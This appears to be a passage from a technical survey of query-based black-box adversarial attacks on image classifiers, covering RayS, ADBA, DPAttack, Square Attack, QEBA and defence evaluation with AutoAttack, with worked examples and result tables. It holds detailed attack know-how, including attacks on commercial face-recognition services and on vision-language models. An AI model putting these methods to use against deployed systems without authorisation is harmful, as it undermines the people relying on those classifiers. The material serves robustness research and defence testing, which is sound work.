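| Prior-Sign-OPT | surrogates | 4.20 | 10.77 | 6.33 | 17.94 |
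| Prior-OPT | surrogates | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

Among the attacks without help, ARS-OPT did best in three of the four columns and did slightly worse than Sign-OPT in the other. Its lead was largest in targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, where its distance from the original image was just over a third of Sign-OPT's. It had no such lead early on. After 2,000 queries in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, its mean distance was 46.6, compared with 44.5 for HopSkipJump and 38.5 for SurFree.

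The best results in the table come from ARS-OPT-S, which draws its probes from 9,408 dimensions, and from PARS-OPT, which adds surrogate models. On Inception-v4, searching fewer dimensions cut ARS-OPT's distance in untargeted attacks by more than half, while momentum alone did not improve on Sign-OPT.

### RayS: directions made of +1s and −1s

An attacker who is limited in ℓ∞ distance can ignore most directions. Each input value may change by up to ε, and if the decision boundary is flat, the best perturbation changes each one by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The direction then has *d* entries, each +1 or −1. That leaves 2^*d* possible directions, but the attacker doesn't have to work out how much to change each value relative to the others.

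These directions suit ℓ∞ limits much better than ℓ2 limits. Changing every value in a 224×224 image by 0.05 produces an ℓ2 distance of 19.4, larger than nearly all the distances in the table above.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches this set by flipping signs. The attack starts with +1 for every value. It flips all the signs, then each half of the list, then each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip only if it lowers *g*. To check a candidate, it first makes one query in the new direction at the best distance so far. If the classifier still gives the original class, the attack drops the candidate. Otherwise, it runs a binary search to measure *g*.

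Suppose an image has eight values, and the classifier gets it wrong when the weighted sum of the changes exceeds 1.12. The weights, which the attacker doesn't know, are 3, 1, 2, 2, −4, −1, −2 and 1. If every value moves up or down by the same amount *r*, the weighted sum is *r* times the total of the weights, with the sign flipped for each value that moves down. If every value moves up, this total is 2, so the class changes once *r* exceeds 1.12/2 = 0.56. The example ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

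| Values flipped | Signs tested | Total | Ray distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | + + + + + + + + | 2 | 0.56 | |
| 1–8 | − − − − − − − − | −2 | none | drop |
| 1–4 | − − − − + + + + | −14 | none | drop |
| 5–8 | + + + + − − − − | 14 | 0.08 | keep |
| 1–2 | − − + + − − − − | 6 | 0.19 | drop |
| 3–4 | + + − − − − − − | 6 | 0.19 | drop |
| 5–6 | + + + + + + − − | 4 | 0.28 | drop |
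| 7–8 | + + + + − − + + | 12 | 0.09 | drop |
| 8 alone | + + + + − − − + | 16 | 0.07 | keep |

Before the last row, the attack also tries flipping values 1 to 7 one at a time and drops each flip. The search ends at 0.07, the smallest distance possible here. It makes 15 one-query checks, and only two candidates need a binary search.

Flipping half the list at once produces most of the improvement, because the first four weights are positive and the next four are mostly negative. The last improvement comes only when values are flipped singly, because values 7 and 8 have weights of opposite sign, and flipping them together loses more on one than it gains on the other.

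On a curved boundary, the search may stop at a pattern that no single flip can improve, even though a better one exists. Chen and Gu prove only that the search reaches such a local optimum given enough queries.

A full pass down to single values takes 7,167 checks at 32×32 and 412,671 at 224×224, so the number of checks needed to recover every sign grows roughly in proportion to *d*. But RayS rarely needs a full pass. On ResNet-50, it found adversarial examples within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 for 99.8% of 1,000 images, with a median of 296 queries. The first 255 checks only get down to 128 blocks of 1,176 values each, so a pattern this coarse was enough for about half the images.

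The median was about the same on CIFAR-10, at 344 queries, although the images there have only 1/49 as many values. HopSkipJump's success rate with 10,000 queries fell from 99.7% on CIFAR-10 to 19.9% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 bound was tighter, at 0.031, and the networks differed, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of image size on RayS. It does show that a 49-fold increase in *d* doesn't necessarily require close to 49 times as many queries.

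RayS also showed that some defences were less robust than gradient attacks had suggested. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, a standard gradient attack left 75% of images correctly classified, while RayS with up to 40,000 queries left 47%. On two better-established defences, RayS did slightly worse than the gradient attacks.

### ADBA: comparing without measuring

RayS needs about ten queries for a binary search to a precision of 0.001. Wang, Zuo and colleagues point out in *ADBA* (2025) that an attacker can choose the better of two directions without measuring the distance to the decision boundary along either. The attacker only has to find one distance at which one direction fools the classifier and the other doesn't.

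Their attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both candidate directions at the current distance. If both fail, it keeps the old direction. If exactly one succeeds, it adopts that one. If both succeed, it tries a shorter distance and adjusts it up or down until only one candidate succeeds.

The best distance to test is the one most likely to separate the two candidates. If each candidate independently has probability *a* of succeeding at some distance, exactly one succeeds with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which peaks at one half when *a* is one half. The ADBA-md version therefore tests at the median of an estimated distribution of ray distances. Its expected number of queries per comparison is four, from two rounds of two queries each. In practice it used between 3.4 and 3.9.

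The attack loses some precision in return. The old direction's true ray distance may be shorter than the recorded distance, so a newly adopted direction may be worse than the old one. Wang and colleagues found that checking for this doubled the queries per comparison and brought little benefit.

On six ImageNet networks, ADBA-md found adversarial examples within 0.05 of the original for at least 99.5% of images, averaging 198 to 686 queries depending on the network. RayS averaged 470 to 1,244. These figures are comparable only within one study, since RayS averaged 1,244 queries on ResNet-50 in this test and 574 in Chen and Gu's.

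### Why blocks avoid an exponential search

If flipping signs were no better than guessing whole patterns at random, neither attack could work on images of this size. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which introduces an attack called DPAttack, includes a bound for pure guessing. To find a pattern whose cosine with the gradient is at least ζ, with a probability of failure of at most *p*, it is enough to draw

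ln(1/*p*) × e^(*C* × *d* × ζ²)

random patterns, where *C* is a constant of at least 1. With *C* = 1, a cosine of 0.1 at 32×32 and even odds of success, this comes to about 1.5 × 10¹³ patterns.

That number is much larger than necessary. The exponent in the proof is half as large before it is rounded up. If the cosine follows a bell curve with a spread of 1/√*d*, as it nearly does for most gradients, about 50 million patterns would be enough. The number still grows exponentially, and at 224×224 the same calculation gives a number with more than 300 digits.

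HopSkipJump's average reaches a cosine of 0.1 with about 49 probes at 32×32 and 2,400 at 224×224. Pure guessing is much worse because it gets no information from a pattern that isn't good enough, whereas an average uses every answer. Sign flipping also accumulates progress, because the attack keeps each useful flip while it tests the next block and so never has to get all the signs right at once.

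If good flips are kept, the number of queries grows in proportion to *d* instead of exponentially, because each value needs its own test. Flipping values in blocks can take fewer queries, but only if the gradient's signs agree within each block. On a flat boundary, a block can contribute at most the absolute value of the sum of its weights. This matches what setting each value separately would achieve if all the signs agree, but if they conflict, the weights cancel, as they did for values 7 and 8.

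If the weights are independent draws from a bell curve, cancellation reduces the effect of changing a block of *n* values together to about 1/√*n* of what setting each value separately would achieve. With 1,176 values per block, the ray distance would be about 34 times the smallest possible. Keeping this ratio fixed would require blocks of a fixed size, so the number of blocks would grow in proportion to *d*.

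Real gradients lie between these extremes. In ImageNet networks, the largest 2% of gradient components formed same-sign runs only about one value long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers, so large blocks suit the most important components poorly. But a rough match is often enough for an attack to succeed. Earlier work on SignHunter, a score-based attack, found that getting the signs of the top 20% to 30% of components right gave success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

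The same paper proves that the agreement between RayS's final pattern and the gradient's signs depends on the errors RayS makes in choosing blocks. The paper assumes these errors are small, but cancellation can make them large, so the theorem doesn't show how well blocks work on a real network.

### DPAttack: keeping regions together

DPAttack, from January 2026, starts from a pattern that resembles a plausible gradient, which it builds without any queries. It cuts the image into small squares and breaks each one down into coarse and fine waves, as JPEG compression does. It measures how much the strength of each wave varies from square to square, draws random waves whose strengths vary by the same amounts, adds them up and keeps only the sign of each value.

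The idea depends on networks being most sensitive to the waves that vary most in photographs. The evidence for this is mixed. For brightness, the correlation was 0.81 on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50, although ResNet-50's correlations for both colour channels were above 0.9. The proof that the starting pattern agrees with the gradient better than chance assumes that this correlation is positive.

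The pattern nevertheless starts much closer to the boundary. On ResNet-50, its mean ℓ∞ distance to the boundary along the ray was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction and 0.518 for RayS's. Randomly coloured squares had a mean distance of 0.091, and simple alternating runs of signs had 0.108. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using many regions of mixed sign, with the frequency calculation adding a little.

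DPAttack treats each run of equal signs as a unit and flips groups of whole runs, because cutting such a pattern into halves and quarters would break up its regions. Like ADBA, it compares two candidates at a time. At 224×224, there are about 6,000 to 20,000 units, depending on the size of the squares, instead of 150,528 values.

To compare the two kinds of search, suppose the gradient's signs form *K* regions, with *n*_k values in region *k*. Up to constant factors, repeated halving needs at least

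Σ log₂(*d*/*n*_k)

tests to recover all the signs, because it must cut the list that many times to isolate each region. DPAttack needs at most Σ γ_k, where γ_k is the number of runs in its starting pattern that overlap region *k*. For a region of one value at 224×224, the logarithm is about 17, while γ_k was close to 1 in the measurements.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a run of seven or more values has a single sign and can't match a gradient whose sign changes at every value. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that signs agree locally and that the starting pattern is already slightly better than chance. Under the theorem, if a picture is enlarged and the gradient's regions grow with it, *K* and *d*/*n*_k stay the same, and so do both bounds, but if the signs change from value to value at every resolution, *K* grows with *d*.

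*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested all three attacks against ResNet-50 on the same 200 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. This version of DPAttack uses about 15 queries per image to choose the size of its squares.

| | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with 50 queries | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Success with 100 queries | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
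| Success with 500 queries | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| Success with 1,000 queries | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| Success with 5,000 queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean queries (budget of 5,000) | 522 | 249 | 180 |
| Median queries (budget of 5,000) | 263 | 102 | 39 |

All three attacks succeeded on every image within 5,000 queries, so their query counts cover the same images. DPAttack's median is less than half of ADBA's, but its mean is only about a quarter lower. Its better start helps most on easy images, many of which need hardly any search.

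Another experiment shows the effect of cancellation more directly. On a network trained to resist attacks, ADBA's search succeeded on 45% of images within 500 queries when it started from all +1s. Starting the same search from DPAttack's pattern lowered the success rate to 37%. DPAttack's own search, which keeps the pattern's regions whole, raised it to 50.5%. A good starting pattern can therefore reduce the success rate if the search splits its regions.

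RayS, ADBA and DPAttack were all designed for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, and moving the image along a generic pattern of signs may never reach that class, however far it goes. Attacks such as GuidedRay therefore concentrate on the starting direction.

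## Square Attack: random search with class scores

RayS and its successors flip the signs of whole blocks of values and keep the flips that bring the decision boundary closer. Square Attack makes similar changes but evaluates them with the classifier's scores, so it doesn't need to locate the boundary. Its perturbation has the full permitted size from the first query, and after that the attack only changes which values go up and which go down.

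### The algorithm

Andriushchenko and colleagues built the attack on random search, a method from 1963 that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. The quantity to improve is the *margin loss*:

margin loss = score of the correct class − highest score among the other classes

This is the score difference *S* with its sign reversed, so it is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

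1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. For each stripe, add +ε or −ε to the red, green and blue values, choosing the three signs at random. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1 and query the result.
2. Look up the current side length, *h*, in a fixed schedule.
3. Place an *h*×*h* square at a random position. For each colour channel, draw one random sign and set the perturbation to +ε or −ε throughout the square, replacing what was there.
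4. Clip and query the new image. Keep the square if the margin loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise undo it.
5. Stop if the margin loss is negative or the query budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

The side length is √(*p* × *w*²), rounded to a whole number, where *w* is the width of the image in pixels and *p* is the share of pixels to change. The share starts at 5% and halves eight times over 10,000 proposals:

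| Proposals | Share of pixels | Side at 32×32 | Side at 224×224 | Values covered at 224×224 | Side at 1024×1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5% | 7 | 50 | 7,500 | 229 |
| 11–50 | 2.5% | 5 | 35 | 3,675 | 162 |
| 51–200 | 1.25% | 4 | 25 | 1,875 | 114 |
| 201–1,000 | 0.63% | 3 | 18 | 972 | 81 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.31% | 2 | 13 | 507 | 57 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.16% | 1 | 9 | 243 | 40 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 0.08% | 1 | 6 | 108 | 29 |
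| 6,001–8,000 | 0.04% | 1 | 4 | 48 | 20 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 0.02% | 1 | 3 | 27 | 14 |

Take the first proposal on a 224×224 image, with ε = 0.05. The square is 50 pixels wide. Suppose its top left corner lands at row 61 and column 101, and the signs are plus for red, minus for green and plus for blue. The square covers 2,500 pixels, or 7,500 of the image's 150,528 values. One pixel inside it originally had the values 0.40, 0.62 and 0.97, which the stripes changed to 0.35, 0.67 and 0.92. The proposal changes them to 0.45, 0.57 and 1.00. (The last would be 1.02 without clipping.)

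On average, half the values in the square already have the sign that the attack draws, so the proposal changes about 3,750 values by 0.1 each. The attack keeps the square if the margin loss falls, for example from 0.50 to 0.43, and restores the stripes if the loss rises to 0.51.

A limit on ℓ2 distance needs a different kind of proposal, because a larger change in one place leaves room for less change elsewhere in the image. The ℓ2 version starts from a 5×5 grid of tiles. Each proposal picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed distance to add a pattern to the other. The pattern has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the window's edges. Every proposal has a total distance of exactly ε before clipping.

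### Why image size matters less

The first squares cover 5% of the picture whether it has 3,072 values or three million, so about 20 of them would tile it. HopSkipJump's probes change every value independently, so their pattern gets finer as pixels are added.

Suppose the loss is linear for small changes, and its gradient has the same value *a* throughout an *h*×*h* square in one colour channel. A proposal that changes all *h*² values by 2ε in the same direction then changes the loss by 2ε*ah*². If each change gets its own random sign instead, most of them cancel, and the loss typically changes by only about 2ε*ah*. The uniform square is therefore about *h* times as effective, which is 7 times at 32×32, 50 times at 224×224 and 229 times at 1024×1024. As the picture is enlarged, the effect of independent noise relative to a uniform square falls in proportion to 1/√*d*, the same decline that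 makes direction estimates require more queries.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a more general version. If the gradient's signs agree within each block, the average effect of a uniform block is proportional to the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The average effect of a block with independent signs is proportional only to the gradient's Euclidean length.

As with RayS's blocks, this advantage disappears if the gradient's signs change at random from pixel to pixel. But a square has some effect if even a slight majority of its 2,500 pixels have the same gradient sign.

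Squares also suit convolutional networks, whose first layer computes each output from a small window of pixels, 7×7 in ResNet-50. An output can change most when every pixel in its window changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. A 50×50 square contains 1,936 and a 25×100 rectangle 1,786, while 2,500 scattered pixels would almost certainly contain none. The argument concerns only the largest possible change in the first layer, and a large change there need not lower the margin loss. The attack also worked on three networks whose filters use pixels spaced apart, with 48 to 86 queries on average and no failures.

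The attack's stripes stay one pixel wide at every image size, so they form a finer pattern on a larger image. If a classifier can be fooled only by pixel-level detail, the attack has more places to try as the image grows. The attack is therefore insensitive to *d* only when coarse patterns are enough to fool the classifier.

### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a form of random search converges. Let δ be the proposal at step *t* and γ_t its step size. The proof assumes that proposals average to zero and that, for some constants *C* and *C*′,

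average of ‖δ‖² ≤ γ_t² × *C*

average of |δ · *v*| ≥ γ_t × *C*′ × ‖*v*‖ for every direction *v*

The second condition means that proposals must have some chance of making progress whichever way the gradient points. If the gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and every step size is γ/√*T*, then after *T* proposals

smallest expected gradient length ≤ 2/(γ*C*′√*T*) × (*F* + γ²*CL*/2)

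where *F* is the expected fall in the loss. The bound approaches zero as *T* grows, so the search gets close to a point where the loss is flat.

The input dimension enters through *C*′. For squares in which every value gets its own random sign, the paper derives *C* = 4*c*ε²*h*² and *C*′ = √2*c*ε*h*²/*d*, where *c* is the number of colour channels. With the best choice of γ, the bound becomes

4 × √(*FLd*/(*pT*))

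If *F* and *L* stay the same, an image with 49 times as many values needs 49 times as many proposals for the same guarantee. A direction estimate has the same linear dependence on *d*.

The actual attack gives each colour channel one sign per square, and for this the second condition fails. If the gradient forms a checkerboard of +1s and −1s, any uniform square with an even side has exactly no effect. (The paper's formula for this pattern, (−1)^(*kl*), appears to be a slip for (−1)^(*k*+*l*).)

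The proof also leaves out the limits on the perturbation and on pixel values, and it requires a smooth loss. It lets the step size shrink, whereas the attack always sets perturbation values to the full +ε or −ε. A point where the loss is flat need not be an adversarial example. The theorem therefore does not show that Square Attack's queries grow in proportion to *d* or guarantee that the attack succeeds.

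### Results on ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on three networks, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The bounds were 0.05 in ℓ∞ distance and 5 in ℓ2 distance. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks. Bandits estimates gradients assuming that nearby pixels have similar ones, and SimBA-DCT adds or subtracts one wave pattern at a time.

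| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 7.1%, 1,100, 385 | 0.7%, 616, 170 | 0.8%, 377, 109 |
| Bandits, ℓ2 | 9.8%, 1,486, 660 | 6.8%, 939, 392 | 10.2%, 511, 196 |
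| SimBA-DCT, ℓ2 | 35.5%, 651, 564 | 12.7%, 582, 467 | 7.9%, 452, 360 |

The median of 1 on VGG-16 means the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. On ResNet-50, the stripes and about ten large squares were enough for half the images. The small squares late in the schedule hardly affect these results.

SimBA-DCT's lower mean query counts on two networks are misleading because they exclude the many harder images on which it failed. On the images where all three ℓ2 attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries on Inception v3 and SimBA-DCT averaged 647. At 224×224, the ℓ∞ bound allows nearly four times the ℓ2 distance that the ℓ2 bound does.

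Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, repeated the ℓ∞ test and got nearly the same means (217, 78 and 31). Placing several squares per proposal made the attack slower, and with 16 squares the mean on ResNet-50 rose to 194. Changing when the squares shrink had less effect, and no schedule Wang tried was best on every network.

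To find out which design choices matter, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied them on ResNet-50. Every variant succeeded on all images.

| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | one per value | random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
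| Square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

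Grouping the pixels into a square made the largest difference. Giving each channel a single sign then halved the mean number of queries again, from 153 to 73, which suggests that one sign is somewhat more common among the gradients within a square. The convergence proof covers a variant close to the one that averaged 153 queries, so the version without a guarantee works better. Stripes mainly help on easy images, since they more than halve the median but cut the mean by only a fifth.

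Even scattered changes with independent signs needed only about 400 queries on average, fewer than Bandits. The attack is fast partly because the bound of 0.05 is loose enough to produce visible changes. At 4/255, less than a third of that bound, the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652. On Inception v3 it rose to 1,013, and the attack failed on 5.4% of images.

Targeted attacks are also much slower. On Inception v3 with the looser bound, Square Attack succeeded on every image but needed a mean of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859. The margin loss worked poorly here, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the strongest competing class keeps changing, so successive squares undo each other's effect. They replaced it with the cross-entropy loss, which takes all the scores into account:

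loss = −(score of the chosen class) + log(sum of e^score over all classes)

The ℓ2 version was less successful. It failed on 33.5% of targeted tasks within 60,000 queries, compared with 24.5% for Bandits.

### A check for defences that hide gradients

Square Attack is useful for testing defences because it doesn't use gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on a defence that averages predictions over random points around the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient attack, had left the defended network 76.1% accurate on ImageNet, but Square Attack cut its accuracy to 0.4%. On a digit classifier with another defence, PGD left 62.4% accuracy after one run and needed up to 10,000 random restarts to lower it to 4.1%, while one run of Square Attack lowered it to 6.1%.

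*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks for testing defences. Square Attack is the only one of the four that doesn't use gradients, and it gets a single run of 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. The network's *robust accuracy* is the share of images it still classifies correctly.

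Square Attack was tested on 49 defended networks as part of a suite of attacks. In 17 cases, it found by itself a lower robust accuracy than the defence's developers had reported. It was the strongest attack in the suite on all nine digit classifiers, tying on one, but was usually weaker on colour images. A well-known CIFAR-10 defence still classified 53.1% of images correctly under Square Attack, compared with 44.0% under the whole suite. For an ImageNet network, the figures were 46.8% and 27.6%.

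Square Attack adds most to the AutoAttack suite in the exceptional cases where it beats the gradient attacks. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. The best gradient attack reduced it to 32.3%, another gradient attack found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack, reports that 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered this to 7.4%.

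An attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as one that uses only class scores. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack therefore gives a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by over 0.2 percentage points more than the gradient attacks do.

Square Attack can fail to expose weaknesses in defences that add randomness. Random variation in the scores may make a square seem to help when it doesn't, so Croce and Hein averaged the loss over 20 queries before accepting one. Even so, one randomised network still classified 78.6% of images correctly under Square Attack, compared with 48.8% under a gradient attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a worse case, in which networks with masked gradients form a simple randomised ensemble. The masking stops gradient attacks, and the randomness stops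 Square Attack. AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, so it can fail to detect the masking.

Scores can also mislead the search on networks that give consistent answers. On three CIFAR-10 defences, Chen and Gu found that Square Attack left 58.2%, 55.3% and 69.0% of images correctly classified, while RayS, which uses only labels, left 42.5%, 44.5% and 46.9%. They argue that a low loss does not always mean an image is close to becoming adversarial, whereas a shorter distance to the boundary is always an improvement. AutoAttack's gradient attacks also exposed the weakness of these defences, and the whole suite left only 34% to 37% of images correctly classified.

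Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) raise another objection, this one to the whole AutoAttack suite. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, they found that simple detectors catch nearly all of its perturbations at the usual bound.

Researchers still use Square Attack as a standard black-box test. *QShield* (2026) uses it to test a defence that includes quantum circuits. *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (Shankar, 2026) pairs it with PGD because some of the models have parts without usable gradients. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the square perturbations but tries other ways of searching over them, and compares these with the original attack.

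Several recent defences are designed to disrupt the search. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) addresses attacks that follow the margin loss, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) addresses both gradient estimation and random search. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) rescales the scores at random. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it does not affect label-only attacks, but it can make a helpful square look harmful to an attacker who uses the scores. If the true margin loss falls from 0.50 to 0.43 and the new scores are multiplied by 1.3, the attacker sees a rise to 0.56.

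### What is lost without scores

Square Attack uses scores only to decide whether the margin loss fell, a yes-or-no answer that contains no more information than a label from a two-class classifier. But the answer compares the new image with the best one so far, while a label compares it with the decision boundary. Here is how a short attack on a photograph of a cat might go:

| Query | Margin loss | Decision with scores | Label |
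|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.50 | start | cat |
| Square 1 | 0.43 | keep | cat |
| Square 2 | 0.47 | undo | cat |
| Square 3 | 0.28 | keep | cat |
| Square 4 | 0.31 | undo | cat |
| Square 5 | 0.09 | keep | cat |
| Square 6 | −0.04 | success | dog |

With labels only, the attack can't distinguish the results of the first five squares from the original stripes. If it required improvement, it would undo all five, so square 6 would land on the original stripes and probably fail. If it accepted ties, it would keep all five, including the harmful ones. Under either rule, it can't rank the proposals until the class changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that a single square rarely lowers the loss by much, so the attack depends on accumulating small gains.

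The search would work without class scores if the attacker could reliably compare two candidate images. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran it on image-reading models that return only text. They asked the model which of two images was less likely to show the original object. Asking for a confidence score produced too few distinct values to guide the search.

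Square Attack gets only one yes-or-no answer from each query, so its minimum number of queries also grows in proportion to *d* when the boundary is flat and its normal is unpredictable. Scores therefore can't fully explain the attack's low query counts, which also depend on networks responding to stripes and patches.

An attacker without scores can construct a substitute. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, added random noise to many copies of an image and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target class. This share varies more gradually than the label, but every measurement takes many queries. They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05:

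| Classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Removing the scores made the median more than 200 times higher. Part of this increase comes from the substitute's inefficiency, since later label-only attacks make better use of each answer.

For untargeted attacks, the gap is now much smaller. With the same bound of 0.05 and limit of 10,000 queries, RayS needed on average about eight times as many queries as Square Attack on ResNet-50 and four times as many on Inception v3. DPAttack later reduced the ratio on ResNet-50 to about two and a half. These ratios are approximate because they combine studies that used different images. They also apply only to untargeted attacks with a fairly loose ℓ∞ bound, where a coarse pattern of signs is often enough.

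## Searching fewer dimensions

Square Attack's patches work because many networks respond to coarse patterns. HopSkipJump and its relatives can also take advantage of this by building every probe from a limited set of coarse patterns. The weighted sums of these patterns form a *subspace*, whose dimension *n* is the number of linearly independent patterns in the set. The attack then needs probes in proportion to *n* instead of the input dimension *d*, but it can't find any part of the boundary's normal outside the subspace.

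### How much of the gradient a subspace covers

QEBA, the attack by Li and colleagues, is HopSkipJump with its probes drawn from a subspace. Near a flat boundary, *B* probes that are perpendicular to each other give

expected cosine ≈ *c* × ρ × √(*B*/*n*)

where *c* is about 0.8 when *n* is large. Here ρ stands for the subspace's *coverage*, which is the length of the part of the gradient inside the subspace divided by the length of the whole gradient.

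Suppose an image has four values, and the attack always changes the first two by the same amount and the last two by the same amount, so *n* is 2. If the gradient is (3, 1, 2, 2), its projection onto the subspace is (2, 2, 2, 2), and the coverage is 4/4.24 = 0.94. If the gradient is (3, −1, 2, −2), its projection is only (1, 1, 0, 0), and the coverage is 0.33.

A random subspace has a coverage of about √(*n*/*d*), or 0.71 in this example. With that coverage, the formula gives a cosine of *c* × √(*B*/*d*), the same as searching all *d* dimensions. Searching fewer dimensions therefore helps only if the subspace's coverage is above √(*n*/*d*).

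Li and colleagues give an example with 100 probes on a 224×224 image. Searching all 150,528 dimensions gives a cosine of about 0.02. A well-chosen subspace with a sixteenth as many dimensions, 9,408, reached a coverage of 0.5, twice that of a random subspace of the same size. They put the resulting cosine at about 0.06, but their formula gives 0.04, and 0.06 would require a coverage of about 0.73. Searching all dimensions would take four times as many probes to reach even 0.04.

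A coverage of 0.5 means that the subspace contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length, because squared lengths add across perpendicular directions. The other three quarters lie outside it. The subspace helps because the gradient's squared length per dimension is four times as large there as the average over the whole input space.

### Coarse pixels, low frequencies and principal components

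Li and colleagues tried three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions:

- **Coarse pixels.** The attack draws a random colour image of 56×56 pixels and enlarges it to 224×224, blending smoothly between neighbouring points. This assumes that nearby pixels have similar gradients.
- **Low frequencies.** The attack adds up random amounts of the coarsest waves in the image, keeping the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction.
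- **Principal components.** The attacker computes gradients for 280,000 images on five surrogate models and finds the 9,408 directions that account for most of the variation among them.

The table shows success rates for targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, using 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The bounds are converted to ℓ2 distance.

| Bound | Queries | HopSkipJump | Coarse pixels | Low frequencies | Principal components |
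|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 12.3 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 12.3 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 3.9 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 3.9 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 3.9 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

With 10,000 queries, QEBA did almost as well as HopSkipJump did with 20,000. It saved roughly half the queries, less than the three quarters that the cosines suggest, perhaps because targeted boundaries bend sharply.

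The three subspaces performed about equally well, given that a single pair of images changes the result by two percentage points. The principal components took by far the most preparation and brought no advantage. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients are too few to find the best directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

QEBA also attacked two commercial face-recognition services. Saving an image to a file would distort its small probes, so QEBA rounds each probe before sending it and averages the changes that remain after rounding, instead of the directions it originally drew.

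### What a smaller search gives up

However many probes an attack uses, the cosine of its estimate can't exceed the subspace's coverage. On a flat boundary, an attack that starts far away and uses *N* probes in total gets to a distance of about

(shortest distance/ρ) × √(1 + π*n*/(2*N*))

The table applies this to a 224×224 image and gives distances as multiples of the shortest one.

| Probes | All 150,528 dimensions | 9,408 at random (ρ = 0.25) | 9,408 well chosen (ρ = 0.5) |
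|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| 5,000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 20,000 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

Searching the well-chosen subspace halves the distance at first but can never get it below twice the shortest distance. After about 59,000 probes, the full search finds a shorter distance than the subspace search does.

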